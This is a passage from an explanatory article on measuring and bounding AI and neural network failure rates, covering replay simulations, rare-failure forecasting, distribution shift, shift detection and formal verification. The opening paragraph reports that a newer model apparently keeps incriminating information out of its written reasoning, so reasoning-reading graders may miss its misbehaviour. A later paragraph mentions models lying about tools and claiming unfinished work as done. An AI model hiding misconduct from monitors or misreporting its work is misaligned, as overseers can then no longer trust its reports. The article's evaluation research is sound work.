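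OpenAI now uses these simulations in its release reports. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the card, Astra is also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. In the earlier study, the graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's written reasoning. If the graders in the Astra simulation did too, they may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, which would account for some of the drop in flags.

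### Replays for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can't get OpenAI's private conversations and may have to use public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

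Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate in a category 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So an outsider with WildChat could often tell a common failure from a rare one, but would be wrong about which model fails less often in more than a third of cases.

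Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the categories of misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. A grader can identify harassment from the reply alone, but it may need to know what the model believed to decide whether the model said something it thought was false.

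*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives somewhat different figures for the same experiments. It also covers GPT-5 and the older o3, and with these models included, the error rises from 3.6 to 4.0 times when the grader can't see the reasoning. It reports that 95 per cent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An evaluator who found 10 failures in 100,000 replayed messages could therefore say only that the real rate was probably between 1 and 110 per 100,000.

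WildChat did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. Its average error there was about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme ratios can dominate such an average, but WildChat was also significantly worse on a score designed to allow for chance at low rates. It did worse because few of the sampled conversations include a long task that a model could lie about. About two thirds have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contain only a greeting.

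Even so, replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. The old conversations could not have contained the behaviour, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never did it. The behaviour came from GPT-5.1, so the prefixes only had to contain questions that gave it an opportunity to occur.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which can't share private data with each other. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge gave nearly the same order, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an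 OpenAI model.

### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says that its replays can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain one example on average, and none 37 per cent of the time. To estimate the rate of rarer failures, an engineer must either extrapolate from failures that nearly happened or make the rare cases more common in the sample.

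*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extrapolation to estimate failure rates. If a model samples its replies, each request has some probability of producing a failure, which the paper calls the elicitation probability. An engineer can estimate this probability by sampling many replies to the same request.

The risk in a large deployment depends heavily on the worst requests, so the question is how the highest elicitation probability grows as more requests arrive. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

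ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. A result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores grow in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 requests. The worst has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or 10^−3, and the tenth worst has 10^−4. Going from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000 has reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, that is, multiplied it by 0.75. A straight line in ψ means that every further tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by 0.75 again:

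| Requests | Exponent | Probability for the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Among 100,000 requests, the shop should expect the worst one to fail about once in 50 tries, even though it saw nothing worse than 1 in 1,000 in its test. (The real method uses all ten scores, not just the two at the ends.)

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with generated requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of the tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of replies. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. In a safety test, forecasting too low is a worse mistake than forecasting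 too high. Across their tests, the forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The worst request isn't the only concern. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, no single one looks dangerous, but the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. In general it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

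where each p is the elicitation probability of one request. Jones and colleagues forecast this as well, by drawing the probabilities from the test results and the extended line.

The line is also useful for greedy decoding. When the choice is between two words, greedy decoding picks the bad one if its probability exceeds one half, and the line gives an estimate of how many requests this will happen on.

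The forecast depends on two assumptions. First, the test requests must come from the same distribution as the real ones, so the forecast does not cover attackers who adapt to the model. Second, the ten highest scores must already belong to the tail that matters. The voucher customers described earlier, who account for 60 of the shop's 1,000,000 monthly conversations, break the second assumption. A test with 1,000 random conversations has about a 6 per cent chance of including even one of them. If it includes none, the line is fitted to the scores of ten conversations about other things, and the forecast does not reflect the voucher conversations.

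Angell and colleagues estimate the failure probability for each request in a test set. Without fitting a line, they then use the share of requests whose probability is below a threshold to calculate how likely a larger set is to contain one above it. If 99.9 per cent of test requests are below the threshold, the chance that 1,000 new requests all fall below it is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. In their experiment, estimates from 30 per cent of 7,725 harmful requests predicted the worst case in the other 70 per cent well. But the set consisted of 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, divided at random. Almost every request must have had versions on both sides, so the result is better evidence about new wordings than about new topics.

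The alternative to extrapolation is stratified sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions of deployment simulation. The engineer divides the traffic into groups, or strata, samples the risky ones more heavily, and then weights each group's failure rate by its share of real traffic:

overall rate = Σ (share of traffic in group) × (failure rate in group).

Suppose that 5 per cent of the shop's conversations concern refunds and that forbidden promises can occur only in those. Then 1,500 refund conversations without a forbidden promise are enough to bound the overall rate at 1 in 10,000, because they bound the rate among refund conversations at 3/1,500, and 0.05 × 3/1,500 = 1/10,000. A plain random sample would need 30,000 conversations, 20 times as many.

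This saving depends entirely on the shop being able to rule out failures in the other 95 per cent of conversations. If it isn't sure, and tests 10,000 of those conversations without finding a failure, that group alone adds 0.95 × 3/10,000, or 2.85 in 10,000, to the overall bound. That is nearly three times the limit. Stratified sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure failures where the shop expects them, but ruling them out elsewhere takes about as many tests as before.

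The same condition applies to the method Angell and colleagues use for single requests, which samples from a model altered to misbehave more often and then corrects for the alteration. The altered model must be able to produce every reply that the original could. If it never produces some kind of failure, the estimate leaves that failure out. To guard against this, they mix the altered model's probabilities with the original's at each token.

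If someone at the shop suspects the vouchers, stratified sampling will expose the failure. The shop can replay all 60 of last month's voucher conversations in a few minutes, and every one will fail. A plain random sample of 30,000 conversations would contain fewer than two of them on average. But if the voucher scheme starts next month, the logs will contain no voucher conversations to replay, so no sampling method will help.

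## Allowing for inputs that change after testing

A replay covers only the traffic in the logs. If the traffic changes afterwards, the failure rate can change too, even if the function stays bit-for-bit identical.

Suppose a software company runs an assistant that fails on 0.01 per cent of short questions and on 1 per cent of agentic tasks, in which it takes many steps with tools. During testing, 95 per cent of requests were short questions and 5 per cent were agentic tasks. A year later, customers have learned what the assistant can do, and the mix is 60 to 40:

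Before: 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.06%

After: 0.60 × 0.01% + 0.40 × 1% ≈ 0.41%

The overall rate is nearly seven times as high, though the assistant is no worse at either kind of request. If the company had promised a rate below 0.1 per cent, it would have kept that promise at release but broken it a year later, even though its code had not changed and its regression tests still passed. In OpenAI's replays, a mismatched environment caused larger errors than changed inputs did, but those replays compared models that people used in similar ways.

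### Reweighting old test results

If the company knows how the mix has changed, it can predict the new rate from its old tests. Let p(x) be the share of input x in the test distribution and q(x) its share in the deployment distribution, where x includes the context. Let L(x) be 1 if the assistant fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. The failure rate in use is

Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × L(x).

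The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, so the company can estimate it by multiplying each old result by the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x) and averaging the products. This is called importance weighting. Here each short question gets a weight of 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63, and each agentic task gets 0.40/0.05 = 8.

Suppose the company had tested 10,000 requests and found 1 failure among 9,500 short questions and 5 among 500 agentic tasks. The weighted estimate is (1 × 0.63 + 5 × 8)/10,000, or about 0.41 per cent, which is correct, but almost all of it comes from the five agentic failures. With three agentic failures, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been 0.25 per cent, and with eight, 0.65 per cent.

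The *effective sample size* is a standard measure of this loss of precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / (9,500 × 0.63² + 500 × 8²) ≈ 2,800.

The 10,000 old results therefore give about as much precision as 2,800 fresh ones, or 28 per cent as many. The formula uses only the weights, so the company can calculate this figure before grading anything. The figure is too high here, though, because the formula assumes that results vary equally in both groups, and nearly all the failures are in the group with the large weight. Comparing the actual variances gives an effective size of about 1,260. The precision depends mostly on the number of agentic tasks, and 1,250 fresh requests would also contain 500 of them. Testing a few thousand more agentic tasks would improve the precision far more than testing more short questions.

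When real conversations don't divide clearly into two groups, engineers can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input an 80 per cent chance of being new, the input's estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Errors in the classifier's probabilities cause errors in the weights.

### A bound that is too loose to use

The company could also use a bound that needs no failure rates for the separate groups. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares:

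½ × (|0.60 − 0.95| + |0.40 − 0.05|) = 0.35.

This is the share of traffic that has moved from one kind of request to another. In the worst case, all of the moved traffic used to succeed and now fails, so the failure rate can rise by at most 35 percentage points, to 35.06 per cent. This bound is correct, but it is 86 times the actual rate of 0.41 per cent, which is too high for a company to plan around. It is so loose because it does not use the test results for agentic tasks.

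The general version in Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, adds a term for how much the correct answers have changed. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a sharper classical bound for a classifier:

new error ≤ old error + discrepancy + λ.

The discrepancy compares the classifier with each member of a chosen family, such as all classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. It measures how much more often the two disagree on the new inputs than on the old ones. Engineers can estimate it without knowing any correct answers, though the computation may be impractically slow. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on the old and new inputs that any single member of the family achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both sets of inputs. Stavropoulos notes that engineers generally can't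 estimate λ without correct answers for the new inputs.

### When reweighting fails

Like replay, reweighting can't cover a kind of input that has never occurred. If the shop's voucher scheme starts next month, p(x) is zero for voucher conversations, so computing their weight would mean dividing by zero.

It also fails if the inputs change within a group. The weight of 8 works only if this year's agentic tasks resemble last year's. If last year's tasks involved editing one file and this year's run for hours, the old failure rate of 1 per cent no longer applies. Smaller groups reduce this problem, but each one contains fewer test results.

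Finally, the correct answers can change. After the shop shortens its return period, customers may keep asking the same questions. All the weights are then 1, so the estimate does not change even though the assistant gives more wrong answers.

### Why inputs alone are not enough

Suppose the shop uses a small network to approve or refuse claims about kettles. It approves every claim that mentions overheating and refuses the rest. The shop tests it on 1,000 claims with known correct answers, or labels:

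| | Valid claims | Invalid claims |
|---|---|---|
| Mention overheating | 450 | 150 |
| Don't mention it | 50 | 350 |

The network makes 200 mistakes, an error rate of 20 per cent. Next month, 840 of 1,000 claims mention overheating. What is the new error rate?

If this is covariate shift, a claim that mentions overheating is still valid 75 per cent of the time, and any other claim is still valid 12.5 per cent of the time. The network wrongly approves 210 claims and wrongly refuses 20, so its error rate is 23 per cent.

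If a faulty batch has caused label shift, there might be 900 valid claims and 100 invalid ones, with each kind worded as before. Then 810 valid claims and 30 invalid ones mention overheating, for a total of 840 again. The network wrongly refuses 90 claims and wrongly approves 30, so its error rate is 12 per cent.

The shop sees the same inputs and decisions either way, so it has to know something about the kettles to choose between 23 and 12 per cent. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that no single method can give the right error rate under both kinds of shift.

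If the shift can be of any kind, no method that uses only the inputs and the network's outputs can guarantee a correct estimate of the error rate. The same inputs and outputs could occur in two worlds, one where the network's answers to some unfamiliar claims are right and one where they are wrong. The method would give the same estimate in both, so it would be wrong in at least one. If 40 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, the two error rates could differ by 40 percentage points. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, the inputs determine its accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift also determine the correct answers.

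Assuming covariate shift doesn't solve this, because an unfamiliar input may have a fixed correct answer that nobody knows. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even under this assumption, successful learning requires the old and new inputs to be similar and some available classifier to do well on both. The paper also describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the training examples greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

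Labels solve the problem where people can get them. The shop can have a grader read a few hundred recent replies and estimate the new failure rate directly. This is often cheap for a chatbot, but the developers of a network that predicts whether a patient will relapse within five years must wait five years for fresh labels.

Without labels, one option is a method whose assumptions usually hold, such as the one Garg and colleagues propose, which estimates the error rate from the network's confidence. Suppose a network is wrong on 10 per cent of its labelled test examples. The method finds the confidence level that 10 per cent of those examples fall below, say 0.7. If 18 per cent of new inputs fall below 0.7, it predicts an error rate of 18 per cent. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But the method works only if confidence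 and error are related as they were in testing. A network trained on the 30-day policy would be just as confident after the change to 14 days, so the method would miss the new errors.

Another option is to let the system abstain, either on single inputs or on a whole batch. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) cites the impossibility results as the reason for studying such algorithms.

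### A sepsis model in new hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network, but the hospitals faced the same question as neural network users: whether a fixed function would work on their own inputs, in this case their patients.

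Such a model is usually measured by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* says Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* says an external validation by Wong and colleagues in 2021 found 0.63. In that validation, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. The meta-analysis combined three external studies, with 922,754 patients or visits, and got 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

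Differences between the patients probably explain only part of the drop. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests two other causes. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors often order them because they already suspect an infection. Epic had also measured success against outcome labels that did not match the clinical definition of sepsis, so the external studies were partly testing the model against a different specification.

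Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients' data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. Most of the improvement seems real, though the study can't show how much of it came from local tuning.

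Even with the new version, a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. Catching 60 per cent of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. At Michigan, 4.1 per cent of the visits analysed involved sepsis, and 13 per cent of alerts were correct. If sepsis fell to 1.8 per cent of visits, as at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and the model detected it as well as before, about 6 per cent of Michigan's alerts would be correct.

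### Equal scores, different functions

Two networks can have the same test score and respond very differently to a shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples similar to the training data but not used in training. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test images but diverged on stress tests with corrupted images. Medical networks showed similar differences when the researchers tested them on images from an unfamiliar type of retinal camera or compared their performance across skin types.

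The functions x and x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) from earlier are an extreme case. Ordinary training leaves much less freedom, but the 2020 results showed that it leaves some.

Later work has found the same problem in newer models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, six times on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. The six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobook recordings, but differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. Choosing the model with the best audiobook score would have meant choosing the one with the worst score on Common Voice.

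All six runs started from identical weights. The seed could affect only the order of the training examples and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Most of the variation remained when the researchers turned dropout off. A larger 8-billion-parameter model showed a smaller gap, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points, but the researchers tested it with only three seeds.

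Training on more data, and more varied data, seems to reduce the variation between seeds. Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequally each model served different groups of speakers. With 460 hours of training data, the seed affected these measures more than the audio compression setting did in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, it did so in only 6. Repeating the same 460 hours three times did not reduce the variation.

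Model size may help too. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models' predictions became more alike across seeds late in training, while smaller models' never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, and a shift is most likely to cause trouble on unusual inputs.

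An average can also hide disagreement on familiar inputs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which two networks trained with different random seeds are both 60 per cent accurate but make the same prediction on only 20 per cent of inputs. Agreement cannot be lower than this, because two networks that are each right on 60 per cent of inputs must both be right on at least 20 per cent.

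A team that retrains its network should therefore repeat its stress tests, even if the training recipe and the usual score haven't changed. Because the network is deterministic, the team doesn't have to worry about the seed again once it has tested and frozen a particular set of weights.

### Detecting a shift

A *two-sample test* checks whether old and new inputs could have come from the same distribution. The software company could sort 20 random requests by type each day and raise an alarm if at least five are agentic tasks. The alarm would go off by chance on about 1 day in 400 if agentic tasks still made up 5 per cent of requests, and on 95 per cent of days if their share had risen to 40 per cent.

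This test works well because the company already knows what to count. For images or text, engineers often compare the network's output probabilities instead. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) notes that this approach can detect artificial changes, such as rotated or cropped images, from about 200 examples. The approach can miss a shift that leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. Two-sample tests can also flag harmless changes, such as customers adding "Merry Christmas" to their messages.

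Ginsberg and colleagues designed a test, the Detectron, to react only to shifts that might make a classifier less accurate. It exploits underspecification by deliberately looking for classifiers that fit the old data but disagree about the new:

1. Take the deployed classifier, its labelled training data and a small batch of new inputs without labels.
2. Train another classifier of the same type to give the correct answers on the training data, but to disagree with the deployed one on the new inputs wherever it can.
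3. Train further classifiers to disagree on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a batch of unseen inputs from the old distribution.
5. Raise an alarm if the classifiers disagree significantly more on the new batch than on the old one.

If the training data leave little doubt about how to label the new inputs, the second classifier can't disagree on them without getting training examples wrong. Its training objective puts getting training examples right ahead of disagreeing. With ten new inputs, each disagreement counts 1/11 as much as a correct training example, so disagreeing on all ten counts less than getting one more training example right.

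The Detectron did better than earlier methods in the researchers' experiments, especially with as few as ten new inputs. An alarm means the training data don't determine the answers, but the deployed classifier may still be right. The test can't detect a change in the correct answers, such as the shorter return period. It also has to train new classifiers for each batch, which is feasible for a small network but not for a large language model.

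### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

A shift test that raises no alarm doesn't usually guarantee a low error rate. *Testable learning with distribution shift*, or TDS learning, does. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, defined it for an algorithm that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from deployment. The algorithm either rejects the new inputs as a whole or accepts them and supplies a classifier. It must meet two conditions, where ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is a small probability that the algorithm itself goes wrong:

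- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, its classifier's error rate on the deployment distribution is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Completeness rules out an algorithm that always rejects, which would be sound but useless. Soundness requires no assumption about the new inputs, but its basic form does require that one rule from a known family gives the correct answers both before and after the shift. Klivans and colleagues prove that without this condition, any algorithm's guaranteed error rate must include a term proportional to λ. The guarantee also holds only on average.

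Comparing the two distributions in full would take too much data, because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of input features. Klivans and colleagues instead compare *moments*, which are averages of products of a few features. The alarm with 20 yes-or-no sensors has over a million possible inputs, but if the readings are coded as +1 and −1, there are only 20 averages of single readings and 190 averages of products of two readings to compare. If these match closely enough, a rule will have nearly the same error rate on the new inputs, provided it can be approximated well from above and below by polynomials whose terms each involve at most two sensors. More complicated rules require comparing averages of products of more sensors.

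The original tests were too strict for practical use. Goel and colleagues showed that tests that match moments could reject after even a tiny shift, and developed *tolerant* versions that accept a shift of about the same size as the permitted error. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended tolerant tests to many more kinds of rule, including long lists of alternatives such as "sound the alarm if A and B are on, or if C, D and E are on". The method repeatedly removes groups of new inputs that are much rarer in the training data than in the new data, taking into account what the classifier predicts for them.

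Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that without assumptions about the training inputs, rejecting whole batches is computationally about as hard as rejecting single inputs. Researchers already had strong reasons to think that rejecting single inputs was intractable even for classifiers with one flat boundary, so efficient batch tests need assumptions about the training data. Another 2026 result is that this obstacle disappears for these classifiers if the algorithm can ask for the correct answers to inputs it chooses before it sees the new batch.

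Stavropoulos tightened the guarantee. Suppose the best classifier in the family is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the inputs haven't changed. The earlier definition allowed an accepted classifier to be wrong about 15 per cent of the time, because it added that 5 per cent to a λ of 10 per cent. The new definition leaves out the 5 per cent, so the limit falls to about 10 per cent. An algorithm can check the new condition without labels for the new inputs, but λ remains unknown.

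These algorithms supply their own fairly simple classifiers, and most require the training inputs to follow a convenient mathematical distribution, such as a bell curve. They can't certify the shop's language model. But when the voucher scheme starts, the shop can reject a batch itself by sending every voucher conversation to staff while the assistant drafts replies that customers don't see. By the rule of three, 300 acceptable drafts would bound the failure rate for these conversations at 1 per cent. At 60 voucher conversations a month, with one draft each, that would take five months.

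## Proving a property for a defined set of inputs

The alarm with 20 yes-or-no sensors is small enough for engineers to test on every possible input. Most networks receive numbers that vary almost continuously, so even a narrow range holds too many inputs to run. Formal verification covers all of them by reasoning about the network's equations. The engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a specification, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

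for every x in X, f(x) satisfies the specification.

A successful proof guarantees that the property holds for every input in the defined set X. The proof doesn't rely on sampling, and the guarantee still holds if the mix of inputs changes, as long as the inputs stay in X and the specification stays the same. It is hard to prove anything useful about a large network, and to choose an X that contains the inputs the network will actually receive.

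### Two kinds of input set

Suppose the shop's warehouse has a cart that follows a painted line. A small network receives the cart's speed x1, in metres per second, and its sideways offset x2 from the line, in metres, and returns a steering command y. The cart may tip over if y reaches 0.3, so the specification is y < 0.3. The engineers want to prove this for speeds from 0.9 to 1.1 and offsets from −0.1 to 0.1.

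These limits could have come from two places, and the calculation is the same for both. An engineer may have taken one recorded example, with a speed of 1 and an offset of 0, and let each number vary by 0.1. The proof would then cover inputs close to that example, but not a cart moving at 0.8. Alternatively, a speed governor and guide rails may physically hold the cart within the limits, in which case the proof covers every input the network should receive.

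For images, engineers can usually define only the first kind of set, because nobody can write down limits on pixel values that pick out photographs of kettles. They therefore tend to prove *local robustness*. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines this as the property that every input in a small neighbourhood of a fixed input gets the same class label. The neighbourhood often lets every pixel change by up to a chosen amount, ε. With ε = 1/255, each pixel of an ordinary image can become one step brighter or darker.

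### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest way to prove a property is to push the input ranges through the network one operation at a time. Suppose the cart's network is

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)

y = h1 − h2

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It is the most common nonlinear step in the networks that verifiers handle.

The smallest possible value of x1 − x2 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the largest is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The range of x1 + x2 is the same. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and h1 and h2 also lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The smallest possible difference is then 0.8 − 1.2 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.8, so

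y is in [−0.4, 0.4].

But when both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = −2x2, so the true range is [−0.2, 0.2]. The steering command never reaches 0.3, although interval propagation can't prove it.

The method loses precision because it treats h1 and h2 as independent. For y to be 0.4, h1 would have to be 1.2 and h2 would have to be 0.8. The first needs a speed of 1.1 and the second needs a speed of 0.9, and the cart can't have both speeds at once.

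The interval is still *sound*, since it contains every possible output, and it would have been enough to prove y < 0.5. A failed proof is not evidence that the property is false. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods like this can make "stupid mistakes" through severe over-approximation, but says they work well in practice.

### Closing the gap

A verifier can avoid the mistake by tracking formulas as well as numbers. If it records that h1 is x1 − x2 and h2 is x1 + x2, the speed cancels at the last step and the verifier gets the exact range.

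This is harder when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, because then no single linear formula describes its output. Consider a smaller example, y = max(0, z) − z/2, with z between −1 and 1. The true range of y is 0 to 0.5, and intervals give −0.5 to 1.5. A tighter method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, for any α from 0 to 1.

Subtracting z/2 from the upper line leaves exactly 0.5. Subtracting it from the lower line leaves (α − ½)z, whose minimum is −0.5 if α is 0 or 1, but 0 if α is ½. Both bounds are therefore exact when α is ½. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In a deep network, though, some slack remains at each uncertain ReLU and accumulates from layer to layer.

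To remove the remaining slack, verifiers use *branch-and-bound*, which splits the problem into parts, computes bounds for each, and splits again wherever the bounds are still too loose. For the cart, plain intervals are enough once the speed range is split into four equal parts. With a speed between 0.9 and 0.95, both h1 and h2 lie between 0.8 and 1.05, so y is at most 0.25. The other three parts give the same limit, which completes the proof. Splitting the offset range instead would not work, however small the pieces, because the intervals for the piece next to −0.1 still allow h1 = 1.2 and h2 = 0.8. A good verifier therefore needs good rules for choosing where to split.

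A verifier can also branch on a ReLU, with one case for negative input and one for positive. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, but a network with n ReLUs whose input sign is uncertain could have 2^n cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every problem. In practice, good bounds let the verifier settle most branches without splitting them further. Many verifiers also search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, since a single input that violates the property disproves it. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

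### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The 2026 competition ran 13 verifiers on the same problems, with a time limit for each problem. α,β-CROWN won. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on six groups of networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Input set | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
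| Aircraft collision advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within stated limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | A whole square, with 2 inputs | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
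| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties within 20 minutes each. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but 77 of their 200 problems were still unresolved after 100 seconds each. Difficulty also depends on the kind of network and the size of the input set. A verifier can often cover the whole operating range of a network that takes a handful of inputs, but it covers only small neighbourhoods when the input is thousands of pixels.

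For the CIFAR-100 networks and the transformers, the benchmark's organisers left out images that a simpler method could verify, so these are not success rates for typical problems.

The counterexamples are useful too. A quarter of the ACAS Xu properties were false for the networks tested, and each time the verifier supplied an input that violated the property. When Katz and colleagues first studied these properties, some checks took days or never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 within the 116-second time limit.

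The controller certificates come closest to what the shop wants for its cart. Each network in that group combines a model of how the system moves, the control policy and a smaller network that marks states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state obeys the safety limits and that a system in a marked state stays among the marked states. Together, these two proofs cover operation for any length of time, unlike a proof about a single steering command. But they depend on the model of the motion, so a correct proof could stop applying to the cart if its brakes wear.

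Engineers can train a classifier to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. The competition included networks trained with a recent method of this kind. On the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, the standard-width version classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and verifiers could prove it correct throughout a neighbourhood of 2/255 for 66.0 per cent. For neighbourhoods of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Verification still timed out after 1,000 seconds in 2,994 of 60,000 attempts on such networks.

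A verifier can also be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claimed proof is much harder, and most verifiers don't produce a proof that a separate program could read. The organisers therefore include problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples, and they award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its two developers wrote in two months with Claude Code, had none in the main track.

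### Transformers

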